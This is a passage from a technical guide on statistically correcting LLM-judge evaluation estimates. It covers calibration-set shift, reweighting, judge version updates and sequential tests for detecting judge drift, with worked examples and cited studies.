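With a J of 0.60, 40% of the gap between the two true rates ends up in the estimate. For conditional calibration, the fraction is $1-\rho^2$, where $\rho$ is the correlation between judge and experts in the calibration set, or 62.5% here. PPI++ relies more on the expert labels and less on the judge, which normally makes it the more precise estimator but makes it do worse when the labels come from a batch of different quality. In this example, the difference estimator's 95% intervals would contain the true rate in only about 20% of studies, and PPI++'s almost never would.

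Lee and colleagues simulated this shift with a judge that has the same error rates as the example's. They held the pool's true rate at 0.50 and varied the calibration set's true rate from 0.25 to 0.75, averaging over 10,000 repetitions with 1,000 pool outputs and 200 labels each. Rogan-Gladen stayed unbiased, while the difference and conditional-calibration estimators were biased whenever the two rates differed. For these settings, the formulas give a bias between −0.10 and +0.10 for the difference estimator and between −0.18 and +0.16 for conditional calibration. At a calibration rate of 0.75, the judge's wrong acceptances and wrong rejections cancel exactly, so the mean residual is zero and the difference estimator leaves the raw 0.60 uncorrected, although the pool's true rate is 0.50.

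Real data show the same pattern. In *Causal Judge Evaluation*, Landesberg and Narayan (2025) propose a conditional-calibration estimator, which fits a curve from the judge's continuous score to the expected expert verdict and averages the curve's values over the pool. They compared it with Rogan-Gladen on 9,999 pairs of answers from Chatbot Arena, in which the first answer won about half the time. They kept the test set fixed and changed the share of first-answer wins in the calibration set. Their estimator was 0.14 too low at a share of 0.30 and 0.14 too high at 0.70, so the error was about 70% of the mismatch between the two sets. Rogan-Gladen's average bias stayed below 0.007. The result is fairly convincing because it favors the method that the paper argues against elsewhere. However, the test changed only the class balance, which is the one change Rogan-Gladen is designed to handle.

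Analysts sometimes create this mismatch on purpose. Lee and colleagues suggest making Rogan-Gladen more precise by using a small pilot to choose how many good and how many bad outputs to include in the calibration set. In the example, their rule would give 93 good and 107 bad outputs. That shortens the interval by only about 1%, and an analyst who later used the same labels in the difference estimator would get an estimate that is off by about 0.014.

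### When the judge's error rates change

Now suppose that the true rate is 0.50 in both sets, but the pool's responses are longer than the calibration set's. The judge is more lenient on longer responses, so its specificity falls from 0.70 to 0.50. It still accepts 90% of the good outputs but now also accepts half of the bad ones, so its acceptance rate in the pool is 0.70.

The difference estimator subtracts the old 0.10 and gives 0.60. Rogan-Gladen, still using a specificity of 0.70, gives (0.70 + 0.70 − 1) / 0.60, or 0.67. The reason for the larger error is the division by J. Let $\Delta$ be the change in the pool's acceptance rate that comes from the changed error rates, here 0.10. With the old error rates the acceptance rate would have been $J\theta + 1 - \text{specificity}$, so Rogan-Gladen computes

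$$\hat\theta_{\text{RG}} = \frac{J\theta + (1-\text{specificity}) + \Delta + \text{specificity} - 1}{J} = \theta + \frac{\Delta}{J},$$

where J and specificity are the calibration set's values. The formula assumes that every change in the acceptance rate comes from a change in the true rate. Since a change in the true rate reaches the acceptance rate only after shrinking by a factor of J, the formula enlarges whatever it sees by 1/J. The difference estimator's error is $\Delta$ itself, and that of PPI++ is $\lambda\Delta$, or about 0.06.

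When a judge's J is 0.60, Rogan-Gladen multiplies the error by about 1.7. Landesberg and Narayan measured an average J of 0.41 on the Arena pairs and only 0.05 on a task about whether code is correct. Rogan-Gladen would multiply the error by about 2.4 on the Arena pairs and by 20 on the code task.

| Estimator | True rate 0.70 in the calibration set | Specificity 0.50 in the pool | Both changes |
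|---|---|---|---|
| Expert labels alone | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| Difference estimator | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.68 |
| PPI++ | 0.63 | 0.56 | 0.69 |
| Rogan-Gladen | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

The true rate in the pool is 0.50 in every column, and no estimator is right in all of them. The last column is the most worrying because the acceptance rate, the most obvious warning sign, barely changes. The judge accepts 72% of the calibration set and 70% of the pool, a difference that could easily be chance. The pool has fewer good outputs, which lowers the acceptance rate, but the judge is more lenient on the pool's outputs, which raises it. Both changes push the difference estimator upward, making it 0.18 too high.

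Even when the acceptance rate changes visibly, the analyst can't tell from it which correction to use. If the calibration set has a true rate of 0.50, a pool acceptance rate of 0.70 could mean that the true rate has risen to 0.67 with the same error rates, or that the true rate is still 0.50 and specificity has fallen. The Rogan-Gladen correction gives the right estimate in the first case, while the expert labels alone give it in the second. The judge's scores look the same in both cases, so only new expert labels from the pool can distinguish them.

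Using the same judge and prompt on the labeled and unlabeled sets doesn't guarantee the same error rates, because sensitivity and specificity also depend on the outputs. For example, a judge that favors longer answers will have a lower specificity wherever the bad answers are longer. Lee and colleagues justify assuming constant error rates on the grounds that evaluators usually apply the same judge and prompt to both sets. They acknowledge that response length could violate this assumption, and suggest estimating the error rates separately for short and long responses, correcting each group, and combining the results.

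This works if the calibration set has enough outputs of each length. With 100 short and 100 long responses, half of them bad, the analyst would estimate each specificity from about 50 outputs. A standard test would detect a drop from 0.70 to 0.50 only slightly more than half the time, so finding no significant difference is poor evidence that there is none. Correcting each group separately is safer whenever there is good reason to expect a difference, even if the test finds no significant difference.

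### Choosing between them

Rogan-Gladen's protection against a change in the true rate makes its estimates less precise, even if the rate never changes. When the calibration and test sets had the same class balance, Landesberg and Narayan's estimator had a typical error of 0.009, and Rogan-Gladen had 0.032. In their main comparison, also without a shift, the 95% intervals had half-widths of 0.015 for their estimator and 0.136 for Rogan-Gladen. They attribute the gap partly to the division by J and partly to Rogan-Gladen reducing a continuous score to yes or no.

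These figures suggest that a mismatch in class balance of roughly four or five percentage points would make their estimator's total error as large as Rogan-Gladen's, if about 70% of the mismatch carries over into its estimate. In the running example, the difference estimator loses its advantage at a mismatch of about nine points, and PPI++ loses it at about six.

PPI or PPI++ is the better choice when the analyst picked the outputs to label at random from the pool. Rogan-Gladen is better when the calibration set has a very different share of good outputs than the pool, but the outputs within each class are similar to the pool's. An old benchmark rarely has such similar outputs, because its bad answers probably came from weaker models and may be easier to recognize as bad.

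### Reweighting for a changed mix of inputs

If the two sets differ only in their mix of inputs, the analyst can weight each residual to make up for it. Let $w(x)$ be the share of inputs of kind $x$ in the pool divided by their share in the calibration set. The estimator becomes

$$\hat\theta_w = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{\text{pool}} f_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{\text{calibration}} w(x_i)\,(Y_i - f_i).$$

Suppose half of the pool's responses are short and half are long, with a true rate of 0.50 for each and the specificities from above. The judge accepts 65% of the pool. The mean residual is −0.10 for short responses, −0.20 for long ones, and −0.15 overall. If the calibration set has 160 short responses and 40 long ones, its unweighted mean residual is −0.12, and the estimate is 0.53. The weights are 0.5 / 0.8 = 0.625 for short responses and 0.5 / 0.2 = 2.5 for long ones. With these weights, the mean residual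 is −0.15, and the estimate matches the true rate of 0.50.

Angelopoulos and colleagues tested a version of this in the original PPI paper, using 2019 census data from California. They estimated how income rises with age, using income predictions from a model trained on the previous year's data. They sampled the unlabeled records so that women were four times as likely as men to appear. With weights to adjust for this shift, their method still needed about 37% fewer labeled records than the classical method (177 versus 282) to establish that the slope was above a chosen value.

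This case was easy, however, because Angelopoulos and colleagues had created the shift themselves and so knew the exact weights, and because the calibration data contained plenty of both men and women. In a judge study, the analyst usually has to decide which features matter and estimate the weights from data. The method also assumes that, for any given kind of output, experts would accept the same share in both sets. Ulichney and Coston make the same assumption, which is untestable without labels from the target set.

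Their setting combines a changed mix of inputs with selective labeling, so the two weights multiply. Suppose long responses need a weight of 2.5 because the calibration source had too few of them, and experts there labeled long responses at a fifth of the rate of short ones. Each labeled long response then counts 12.5 times as much as it would if the source had matched the pool's mix and experts had labeled long and short responses at the same rate. In experiments with hospital records, correcting for both problems tracked a prediction model's true error more closely than correcting for either alone.

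### What poor overlap does to the weights

Weighting does not add new labels. A common measure of how much information remains after weighting is the *effective sample size*, $(\sum w_i)^2 / \sum w_i^2$, which equals the number of labels when all weights are equal and falls as the weight concentrates on a few labels. In the table, half the responses in the pool are long, and the number of long responses among the 200 labeled ones varies.

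| Labels on short and long responses | Weight of a long response | Effective sample size | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 and 100 | 1 | 200 | 0.034 |
| 160 and 40 | 2.5 | 128 | 0.044 |
| 190 and 10 | 10 | 38 | 0.082 |
| 198 and 2 | 50 | 8 | 0.181 |

With two labeled long responses, one wrong acceptance by the judge moves the estimate by 0.25. The standard error of 0.181 also assumes that the analyst knows how variable the residuals are. If the judge is right on both long responses, their residuals don't vary, and the computed interval will be far too narrow. If the calibration set contains no long responses, weighting can't correct for the judge's errors on them.

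Landesberg and Narayan derive a lower limit on the standard error of weighted estimates. For a region that holds a share $\alpha$ of the target outputs but only a share $\beta$ of the labeled ones, the limit is

$$\frac{\sigma\,\alpha}{\sqrt{\beta n}}\,\sqrt{1+\chi^2},$$

where $\sigma$ is the smallest spread of the outcome within the region and $\chi^2$ measures how differently the two sets are distributed inside it. For the third row of the table, using the spread of the residuals, $\alpha$ is 0.5, $\beta$ is 0.05 and the limit is 0.081, which is nearly all of the standard error.

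Analysts often shrink or smooth extreme weights to reduce the variance. This raises the effective sample size without adding any information about the missing kinds of output. When Landesberg and Narayan weighted one model's logged responses to evaluate others, the effective sample size was below 1% of the total for every model that really differed from the first. Smoothing raised it above 80%, but the weighted estimates still ordered pairs of models correctly only 47% of the time, which is about chance. This was partly because the probabilities behind the weights were unreliable, and partly because the logs contained too few responses of the kind the other models typically write. Since a high effective sample size after smoothing doesn't prove good overlap, the analyst should report the raw weights and count the labels in each important group. If a group has too few, adding a handful of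 labels there will usually help more than adjusting the weights.

### Which outputs the estimate is about

When the labeled and unlabeled outputs differ, the "true rate" depends on which outputs the analyst means. *Generalized Prediction-Powered Inference, with Application to Binary Classifier Evaluation* (Zou, Witten and Williamson, 2026) distinguishes the rate among all outputs, the rate among only the unlabeled ones, and the rate among only the labeled ones. Its example is a social media company that labels comments mainly from accounts with many followers.

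Suppose 2,000 comments come from large accounts, and 10% of them break the rules. Another 8,000 come from small accounts, and 30% of those break the rules. The company labels half of the comments from large accounts and 5% of those from small accounts. The weights and resulting rates are as follows, where $\pi$ is a comment's chance of being labeled.

| Target | Weight on a labeled comment | Large accounts | Small accounts | True rate |
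|---|---|---|---|---|
| All comments | $1/\pi$ | 2 | 20 | 26.0% |
| Unlabeled comments | $(1-\pi)/\pi$ | 1 | 19 | 27.7% |
| Labeled comments | 1 | 1 | 1 | 15.7% |

A company that reports on the whole platform needs the first row, and one that wants to know how many violations it has missed needs the second. The two targets are almost identical in the running example because experts label only 2% of the pool. The rate among the labeled outputs differs from both, and an analyst who forgets the weights will estimate that rate instead without noticing.

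For each target, Zou and colleagues also choose a weight for the model's predictions, as PPI++ does. In their simulations, the intervals had close to the intended coverage even when the "predictions" were random numbers. However, each of the 50,000 simulated observations had between a 20% and an 80% chance of being labeled, which is much better overlap than most judge studies have. The method still works when the analyst has to estimate $\pi$, provided the model for $\pi$ is correct.

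### Checking for a mismatch before collecting more labels

An analyst can compare any feature recorded for both labeled and unlabeled outputs, such as length, topic, language or judge score. The standardized difference is the gap between the two means, divided by the feature's standard deviation and by $\sqrt{1/n + 1/N}$. If both sets come from the same source, this value should lie between −2 and 2 about 95% of the time. In the example with a calibration rate of 0.70, the judge's acceptance rates of 0.72 and 0.60 give a standardized difference of 3.4, a clear sign that the sets differ. When specificity changes as well, the rates are 0.72 and 0.70, and the standardized difference is only 0.6, which is within the expected range.

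With 20 unrelated features, about one will fall outside the range by chance, so the whole pattern is more informative than the largest value. *Summary-powered prediction under distribution shift* (Zhang and Rothenhäusler, 2026) plots such differences for pairs of stores in a sales dataset. The differences followed a bell curve, but with a wider spread than sampling error would produce. This fits a model in which many small, random changes affect both the inputs and the relationship between inputs and outcomes. Reweighting by inputs can't fully correct such a shift.

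Under this model, the variance of an average from the calibration source is proportional to $1/n + \delta^2$, where $\delta^2$ is the strength of the random shift. More labels reduce only the first term. If the standardized differences in a judge study had a spread of 2 instead of 1, and the residuals shifted in the same random way, the standard error in the running example would rise from 0.031 to about 0.062. Whether judge residuals behave this way is an open question, but widening the interval is more honest than ignoring a visible mismatch.

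None of these checks uses expert verdicts from the pool. Landesberg and Narayan propose comparing residuals directly by collecting a few new labels in each setting where the analyst wants to reuse a correction, including each new time period or group of users.

### A fixed judge on a changing stream

Teams that monitor a deployed system often track how well the judge agrees with experts. That agreement can fall because the judge has changed, but it can also fall because the cases have changed, even if the judge returns the same verdict on every old output.

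The example's judge agrees with experts on 80% of outputs when half are good. If only 10% are good, it agrees on 72%, because more of the stream is now the kind it handles worse. Cohen's kappa falls from 0.60 to 0.28. The raw acceptance rate is now 0.36 where the true rate is 0.10, so its error has grown from 0.10 to 0.26. Yet the judge's error rates are the same as before. (Scoring old outputs again would show whether the judge itself had changed.)

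Angelopoulos and colleagues worked with a real stream of this kind, images from an underwater microscope that records plankton. They trained an image classifier on data up to 2012, used 421,238 labeled images from 2013 for calibration, and estimated the amount of plankton among 329,832 images from 2014. The main change between the two years was in how often plankton appeared relative to other organic matter. The classifier's own count for 2014 was wrong by more than its interval allowed. They corrected it by estimating how often the classifier confuses each class with the other and solving for the true shares. For two classes, the resulting estimate is the same as Rogan-Gladen's, and its interval contained the count from hand labels. (Few judge studies will have hundreds of thousands of labels for estimating the error rates, so they should expect much wider intervals.)

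That correction would have failed if the new images had also been harder to classify. To tell the two cases apart for an AI judge, the analyst needs recent expert labels and should compare the judge's sensitivity and specificity over time, rather than overall agreement. If both are stable, the old labels can still be used for a Rogan-Gladen correction. If either has changed, the analyst must estimate the correction from recent outputs, or at least from old outputs of the same kinds.

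Recent labels are scarce, so estimates based on them are less precise. In the running example, the difference estimator has a standard error of about 0.062 with 50 new labels and 0.031 with the 200 old ones. The old labels give a smaller typical error as long as the mean residual has moved by less than about 0.05. Near that limit, however, the interval from the old labels is misleading, while the wider interval from the new labels keeps roughly its stated coverage.

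## Handling a judge that changes during the study

If the judge changes during the study, its error rates can change even when the outputs keep coming from the same source. The correction can then be wrong even if the new version is better, because it removes the errors of the version that scored the labeled outputs. (*PromptOps* (2026) uses the ambiguous term "judge drift" for a different problem, in which a fixed judge agrees less with people because the cases have changed.)

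### What counts as a change

For the correction, the judge is everything that turns an output into a score. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) counts the prompt, the decoding settings and the parser (the code that extracts a verdict from the judge's reply) as part of the judge.

| What changes | Example | What to record |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The provider releases a new version or serves a compressed copy | Dated model identifier and host |
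| Prompt | A developer rewords the rubric or swaps the worked examples | Full text of the prompt |
| Scoring threshold | A score of 6 now counts as acceptance, instead of 7 | The score before the threshold |
| Decoding settings | A developer raises the temperature, which makes replies more random | All sampling and length settings |
| Parser | An unreadable reply now counts as a rejection | The raw reply and whether the parser could read it |
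| Service | The provider changes its routing, hidden instructions or safety filters | The time of each call, and repeat scores on fixed outputs |

A change of threshold is the easiest change to undo because an analyst who kept the original scores can apply either threshold to all of them. Missing records can make a result impossible to interpret. In one experiment by Yang and colleagues, pairs of judges debated their verdicts, and accuracy rose by up to 32 points between the opening round and the end. But the software had counted every unreadable opening reply as a vote for answer A and kept no log of how often this happened, so nobody can tell how much of the gain came from the debate.

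Service changes are the hardest to notice. Abraham and Bucknall (2026), in *Silent Updates*, examined nine model providers and found that only five have documented identifiers that customers can use to request a fixed version. None gives outsiders a way to verify which model answered. One DeepSeek model name stayed the same through ten documented releases over nineteen months. Setting the temperature to zero doesn't prevent these changes, because it only reduces random variation within a version.

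Customers can at least test whether a model service has changed. For *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) sent the single letter "x" to 189 model services every hour for over four months and compared the probabilities that each model gave to possible next tokens. They found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in models with public weights, though no provider confirmed any. Hourly checks of one service cost about 14 cents a year.

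Many services don't reveal these probabilities. For those services, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, 2026) look for prompts on which two next tokens are almost tied, so that even a tiny change in the model alters how often each one appears. They also point out that faults can have the same effect as updates. In 2025, infrastructure bugs at Anthropic degraded 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at their peak and went unnoticed for weeks. A study that used this model as its judge could have mixed normal and degraded scores even though the model version stayed the same.

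Both tests detect a change in the model's replies, which may or may not affect how it judges. An alarm is therefore a reason to have the judge score the expert-labeled outputs again.

### Two versions in one pool

Suppose the analyst in the running example has scored the 200 labeled outputs and half of the pool when the provider updates the judge. Its sensitivity stays at 0.90, but its specificity rises from 0.70 to 0.85. The old version's acceptance rate was 0.60 on the first half of the pool, and the new version's is 0.525 on the second half, so the overall rate is 0.5625. Applying the old correction of −0.10 gives an estimate of 0.4625, when the true rate is 0.50.

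The new judge makes half as many wrong acceptances, but the old correction still subtracts the full number. PPI++ is slightly more accurate, at 0.48, and Rogan-Gladen is less accurate, at 0.44. The difference estimator's 95% intervals would contain the true rate in about 78% of studies. If the new version had scored the whole pool, the estimate would be 0.425 and coverage would be about 33%.

A drop in acceptance from 60% to 52.5% is far too large to be chance with 5,000 outputs in each half, and a plot over time would show it. But the drop could also mean that the later outputs were worse. Scoring the pool in random order removes most of this ambiguity because it makes the outputs in both halves alike on average, so a sudden break in the acceptance rate would almost certainly come from the judge.

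Mixing judge versions doesn't bias the corrected estimate if the calibration set contains the same mixture as the pool. Suppose the analyst scores all 10,000 outputs first, then randomly draws 200 for the experts to label and calculates each residual from the score already on file. About half of those scores come from each version, and the expected mean residual is −0.0625, which is the right correction for the mixed pool. The identity from the start still holds because it requires only that each output have one recorded score, however that score was produced. The error in the example arises because the old version scored every labeled output and the new version scored half of the pool.

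### Repairing the estimate

To correct for the change, the analyst first checks the records to see which version of the judge scored each output, then scores the labeled outputs again with the new version. In a typical calibration set, the new version rejects 10 of the 100 good outputs and accepts 15 of the 100 bad ones, so the mean residual is (10 − 15) / 200, or −0.025.

The old expert labels remain usable because they describe the outputs, which haven't changed. Only the judge score in $Y_i - f_i$ is out of date. Replacing 200 scores takes minutes, whereas collecting 200 new expert labels might take weeks. Reusing the labels is valid only under three conditions. The text of each output must be exactly the same, since regenerating an answer creates a new output. The experts must have answered the same question that the judge now answers, so a prompt that adds safety to a rubric about helpfulness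 requires new labels. Finally, the new prompt must not have been tuned on these labels.

The analyst should rescore all 200 cases with the new version of the judge, including those the old version scored correctly. *PromptOps* notes that revising a prompt to fix known failures can introduce errors on cases the judge previously handled well.

What remains is the half of the pool that the old version scored. The analyst can rescore it with the new version, or keep the old scores and correct each version's share separately. With $N_v$ for the number of pool outputs that version $v$ scored, the separate correction is

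$$\hat\theta = \sum_v \frac{N_v}{N}\left(\bar f_v + \bar r_v\right),$$

where $\bar f_v$ is the version's mean score on its own share and $\bar r_v$ is its mean residual on labeled outputs representative of that share. In the example, the old half gives 0.60 − 0.10 and the new half gives 0.525 − 0.025, both equal to 0.50.

| What the analyst does | Extra judge calls | Estimate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
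| Keeps the old correction | 0 | 0.46 | 0.031 |
| Corrects each half with its own 100 labels | about 100 | 0.50 | 0.028 |
| Rescores the labeled outputs and the old half of the pool | about 5,200 | 0.50 | 0.025 |

Rescoring everything is more precise here because the new judge is better. If it were worse, keeping the old scores for half of the pool would be more precise. Correcting each version separately requires enough labels for each, which becomes a problem if the provider updates the model five times. It also requires reliable records and labeled outputs that the old version has scored. Without them, rescoring is often the only option, because the old version may no longer exist. Dietz, Zendel and colleagues warn in *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025) that providers may retire or update models without notice, and conclude that researchers have to keep validating their judges against people.

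A newer judge may not have smaller errors, so its errors need to be measured. Yang and colleagues used three sets of human preferences to make 18 comparisons between adjacent versions or sizes of a judge. Only two showed a clear gain in accuracy, both from replacing a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with a 4-billion-parameter one. The comparisons between successive MiniMax releases showed no clear gain.

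### Three kinds of version change

*LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (Zhang and Yang, 2026) is the most detailed study of judge updates. Zhang and Yang had three judges score the same 348 machine learning research proposals before and after an update, and kept everything except the judge's weights fixed. The weights were downloadable, so no provider could alter them. The proposals had known reviewer scores and verified defects, and the researchers registered their main analyses before seeing the judges' scores. Forty-eight of the proposals served as *anchors*, fixed items that each version scores so that the versions can be compared. The anchors included 12 sound proposals, 12 flawed ones and 24 not selected for either quality.

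They describe a judge version $v$ with a simple model:

$$s_v(x) = g_v\left(w_v^{\top} z(x) + b_v\right).$$

Here $z(x)$ contains the judge's assessments of proposal $x$ on criteria such as soundness and novelty, $w_v$ is the importance of each criterion, $b_v$ is an overall offset, and $g_v$ converts the total into a score. An update can change any of these parts:

- If only the offset changes, the scale has a **moved origin**. The new version is more lenient or stricter on every proposal, but ranks them in the same order.
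- If the importance of the criteria changes, some pairs of proposals swap places. This is a **changed order**, and no formula applied to the old scores can reproduce it, because two proposals with the same old score may now have different ones.
- If $g_v$ becomes nearly flat, good and bad proposals get almost the same score. This is **lost resolution**.

The table shows score changes in standard deviations. Rank agreement is Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones.

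| Update | Shift on anchors | Shift on the pool | Rank agreement | Share of top 30% replaced | Tied pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 | 0.31 more lenient | 0.33 more lenient | 0.61 | 37% | 18% |
| Gemma 3 to 4 | 0.30 stricter | 0.11 stricter | 0.51 | 39% | 26% |
| Mistral-Small 3.1 to 3.2 | 0.65 more lenient | 0.45 more lenient | 0.18 | 59% | 86% |

Zhang and Yang classify the Qwen update as mainly a moved origin and the Gemma update as a changed order. The new Gemma version was 0.80 standard deviations stricter on the weakest third of the pool and 0.43 more lenient on the strongest third. These differences mostly canceled, and the average shift on the pool was not statistically significant, so comparing only the averages would have missed most of the change.

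Mistral-Small 3.2 lost resolution, giving 93% of the pool the same score. It still wrote a specific justification for each proposal, and when asked only to list defects, it found more in the flawed anchors than in the sound ones. It failed to turn these assessments into distinct scores. Rewording the prompt without changing its meaning restored some of the spread in scores, and the same version did not have this problem on a set of 48 code samples.

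The update does not account for all of the 59% turnover in Mistral's top group. That figure is not far from the 70% expected by chance between two unrelated selections of 30%, but the old version was already unreliable. When Zhang and Yang scored the pool twice with Mistral-Small 3.1, 38% of its top group changed between the two passes. After allowing for such noise in both versions, they attribute an excess of 14 percentage points to the Mistral update and 12 to Qwen's. Gemma's update disturbed the selection most by this measure, with an excess of 35 points.

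Giving both versions the same background facts about each proposal barely reduced the differences, and irrelevant facts reduced them about as much. Extra context in the prompt is therefore unlikely to restore the old scores.

### What a corrected average can tolerate

Once the analyst has scored a representative set of labeled outputs with the new version, the difference estimator is valid under all three kinds of change, as it is for any judge. The kind of change affects how much the judge still contributes and whether its individual scores are useful.

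| Kind of change | Corrected average | Precision | Ranking of individual outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moved origin | Valid | Unchanged | Same order, but a fixed pass mark accepts more or fewer |
| Changed order | Valid | Better or worse, depending on agreement with experts | Different |
| Lost resolution | Valid | No better than expert labels alone | Mostly arbitrary |

The new correction removes a constant shift in the scores. With a yes-or-no judge, the same shift moves outputs across the threshold and so changes the judge's sensitivity and specificity. When Zhang and Yang compared GPT-5.4 with GPT-5.5, the order of the proposals was fairly stable, but the two versions gave different verdicts on 33% of the pool at a pass mark of 6 out of 10.

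A changed order can do harm that the averages don't show. If an update turned the example's judge into the poorer one from the first table, the acceptance rate and the correction would stay the same, but the estimate would be less precise and the individual verdicts much less reliable. A changed order can also be an improvement. Gemma 4 agreed with the human reviewers better than any of the other five judges.

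Suppose a new judge has lost resolution and accepts 93% of outputs regardless of quality. The difference estimator then has a standard error of 0.040, compared with 0.035 for the 200 expert labels alone. PPI++ gives such a judge almost no weight and relies almost entirely on the expert labels, so its standard error is also about 0.035. Rogan-Gladen fails.

Correcting the average score does not fix a ranking. The difference estimator adds the same number to every output's score, so their order stays the same. If a study uses the judge to choose the best outputs, or to find the worst ones for review, it has to rescore all of them when a change in the judge alters their order. If the judge has become less able to tell outputs apart, the study has to find another judge.

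Zhang and Yang found that using a fitted curve to convert old scores into new ones, instead of rescoring the pool, worked poorly. For Qwen, a line fitted on 24 anchors overcorrected, changing an average gap of 0.18 standard deviations into a gap of 0.20 in the opposite direction. Fitting the line on 40 or more randomly chosen proposals removed about three quarters of the average gap. For Gemma, fitting it on even 80 random proposals typically removed only a quarter. For both models, a line fitted on the whole pool explained less than 8% of the variation in how individual proposals' scores changed.

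Zhang and Yang suggest running a check that takes about 200 judge calls before adopting a new version. A judge fails if it gives more than half of the anchors the same score or barely separates sound anchors from flawed ones. They recommend rescoring if the new ranking differs from the old by more than repeat scoring would explain, and recalibration if only the pass-or-fail decisions differ, on more than 10% of anchors. They set these thresholds after seeing much of the data, so the numbers are provisional. Under this check, two later pairs of commercial models needed recalibration. Recalibrating reduced the GPT pair's disagreement from 33% to 19%, but they didn't test the benefit on the other pair.

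### Telling a changed judge from a worse system

When a company monitors a product with a judge and the average score falls, either the product has become worse or the judge has become stricter. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) separates the two with an *anchor set*, a fixed set of outputs whose human labels are also fixed. After every few new outputs, the current judge scores one randomly chosen anchor. Changes in the product can't affect the anchors, so if the average gap between the judge's scores and the human labels on them changes, the judge has changed.

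Li tests for such a movement with a sequence of bets. The test starts with a "wealth" of 1 and multiplies it after each anchor score by

$$1 + \lambda_i\,(\tilde q_0 - \tilde g_i).$$

Here $\tilde g_i$ is the judge's score minus the human label, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, and $\tilde q_0$ is the original judge's average on the same scale. The size of the bet, $\lambda_i$, may depend only on earlier scores. If the judge hasn't changed, the term in brackets averages zero, so the expected wealth stays at 1. Ville's inequality then implies that the chance of the wealth *ever* reaching $1/\alpha$ is at most $\alpha$. The analyst can check the wealth after every score and stop at any time without increasing the risk of a false alarm, which is why such tests are called *anytime-valid*. With $R$ scoring criteria and bets in both directions, Li raises the alarm at $2R/\alpha$.

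In the running example, the original judge's mean gap is +0.10, which rescales to 0.55. With a bet of 0.5 that the judge has become stricter, the wealth grows by 2.5% when judge and expert agree, grows by 27.5% when the judge rejects a good output, and falls by 22.5% when the judge accepts a bad one. For the original judge, these changes average zero. After specificity rises to 0.85, wrong acceptances are half as common and the wealth typically grows by about 1.5% per anchor. With one criterion and an $\alpha$ of 0.1, the alarm is raised when the wealth reaches 20, which takes about 200 anchor scores. At one anchor for every five new outputs, that would be about 1,000 outputs after the update.

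A second test of the same kind monitors the product's scores, and Li combines the two alarms with a rule. If the anchor alarm comes first, or within a set number of outputs after the product alarm, the rule attributes the change to the judge. If the product alarm comes first and no anchor alarm follows within that many outputs, the rule attributes the change to the product. A longer waiting period delays the decision but prevents a stricter judge from being mistaken for a worse product when the product alarm comes first.

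Li tried the method on ratings of assistant answers and of summaries, in simulated streams of 1,200 outputs where the judge changed after the first 300. Each stream had 200 anchors, one after every five outputs, and Li ran each condition 60 times. The judge was Gemini 3.1 Pro, and Li made two real changes to it.

- **New model.** Gemini 3.5 Flash replaced the judge and was slightly more lenient, by at most 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. The anchors revealed this in all 60 runs on assistant answers, typically after about 500 outputs, and in 50 of 60 runs on summaries. No run blamed the product. But that is partly because the product test looks only for falling scores, which a more lenient judge doesn't cause.
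- **Stricter prompt.** The same model received instructions to grade more harshly, which lowered most scores by 0.04 to 0.15 on assistant answers and by 0.10 to 0.23 on summaries. This is the harder test because it makes the product look worse. With a waiting period of 300 outputs, the verdict was correct in 110 of 120 runs on assistant answers and in all 120 on summaries. (In half of these runs the product had changed as well, and "judge" counts as correct there.) With a wait of only 50, the errors on assistant answers rose from 10 to 29.

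The number of anchors matters. With 50 anchors and one after every 20 outputs, the method wrongly attributed the change to the product in 48 of 60 runs on assistant answers in which only the judge had changed, this time by a simulated shift of −0.25. The product alarm went off long before the anchors had provided enough evidence of a change in the judge.

### Why repeated tests raise false alarms

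Many teams instead run an ordinary significance test on recent scores each time a new one arrives. Li applied this method to the same anchor scores at the usual 5% level. Among streams in which nothing changed, it raised a false alarm on 75% of the assistant-answer streams and 67% of the summary streams.

The 5% false-alarm rate applies to a single test. Over $k$ independent tests, the chance of at least one false alarm is $1 - 0.95^k$, which is 40% for 10 tests and 75% for 27. Each of Li's streams had 240 anchor scores, which allowed a couple of hundred tests. Successive tests share most of their data, so the chance of a false alarm is well below that for 240 independent tests, but it is still far above 5%. In 16 of 60 streams with a real change, the alarm came before the change.

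Li also tried Page-Hinkley, a classical method for detecting changes, with its threshold set on separate streams without drift. It raised false alarms on only 8% of the assistant-answer streams but detected the lenient new model in 8% of runs. The betting test raised false alarms 3% of the time and detected the new model 97% of the time.

A study that scores a fixed pool once rarely needs continuous monitoring. The analyst can have the judge score all 200 labeled outputs at the start and again at the end, then make one planned comparison. If the new version of the judge corrects 15 of the 30 wrong acceptances and changes nothing else, 15 verdicts change in the same direction. If changes in either direction were equally likely, the chance of all 15 going the same way would be about 0.00006. This comparison is much more sensitive than Li's test because it compares each output with its own earlier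 score, while Li's test compares randomly drawn anchors with an overall average. A few planned checks are also fine if the analyst divides the 5% significance level among them, for instance by running five tests at the 1% level. Judges with a temperature above zero change some verdicts even when the version stays the same, so scoring the set twice at the start shows how much variation is normal.

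### What anchors can miss

Anchors reliably show that a judge has changed, but they measure the size of the change correctly only if they resemble the pool. Zhang and Yang's anchors overstated Gemma's average shift (0.30 standard deviations, compared with 0.11 on the pool) and understated the GPT pair's (0.45, compared with 0.73). They probably overstated Gemma's shift because the new version was stricter mainly on weak proposals, and a quarter of the anchors had been chosen for their flaws. Deliberately choosing anchors helps detect lost resolution because it guarantees clear examples of good and bad work. For the correction, however, the analyst needs labeled outputs drawn at random from the pool, or weights that compensate for how the outputs were chosen. The original calibration set usually meets this requirement and can also serve as the anchor set.

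An anchor set also provides little evidence about kinds of output that it doesn't contain. An anchor set of code samples would not have revealed the collapse of Mistral-Small 3.2 on research proposals. Li's test combines all topics, so it would be slow to detect a judge that had changed only on questions about code. Testing each topic separately would solve this but leave fewer anchors for each.

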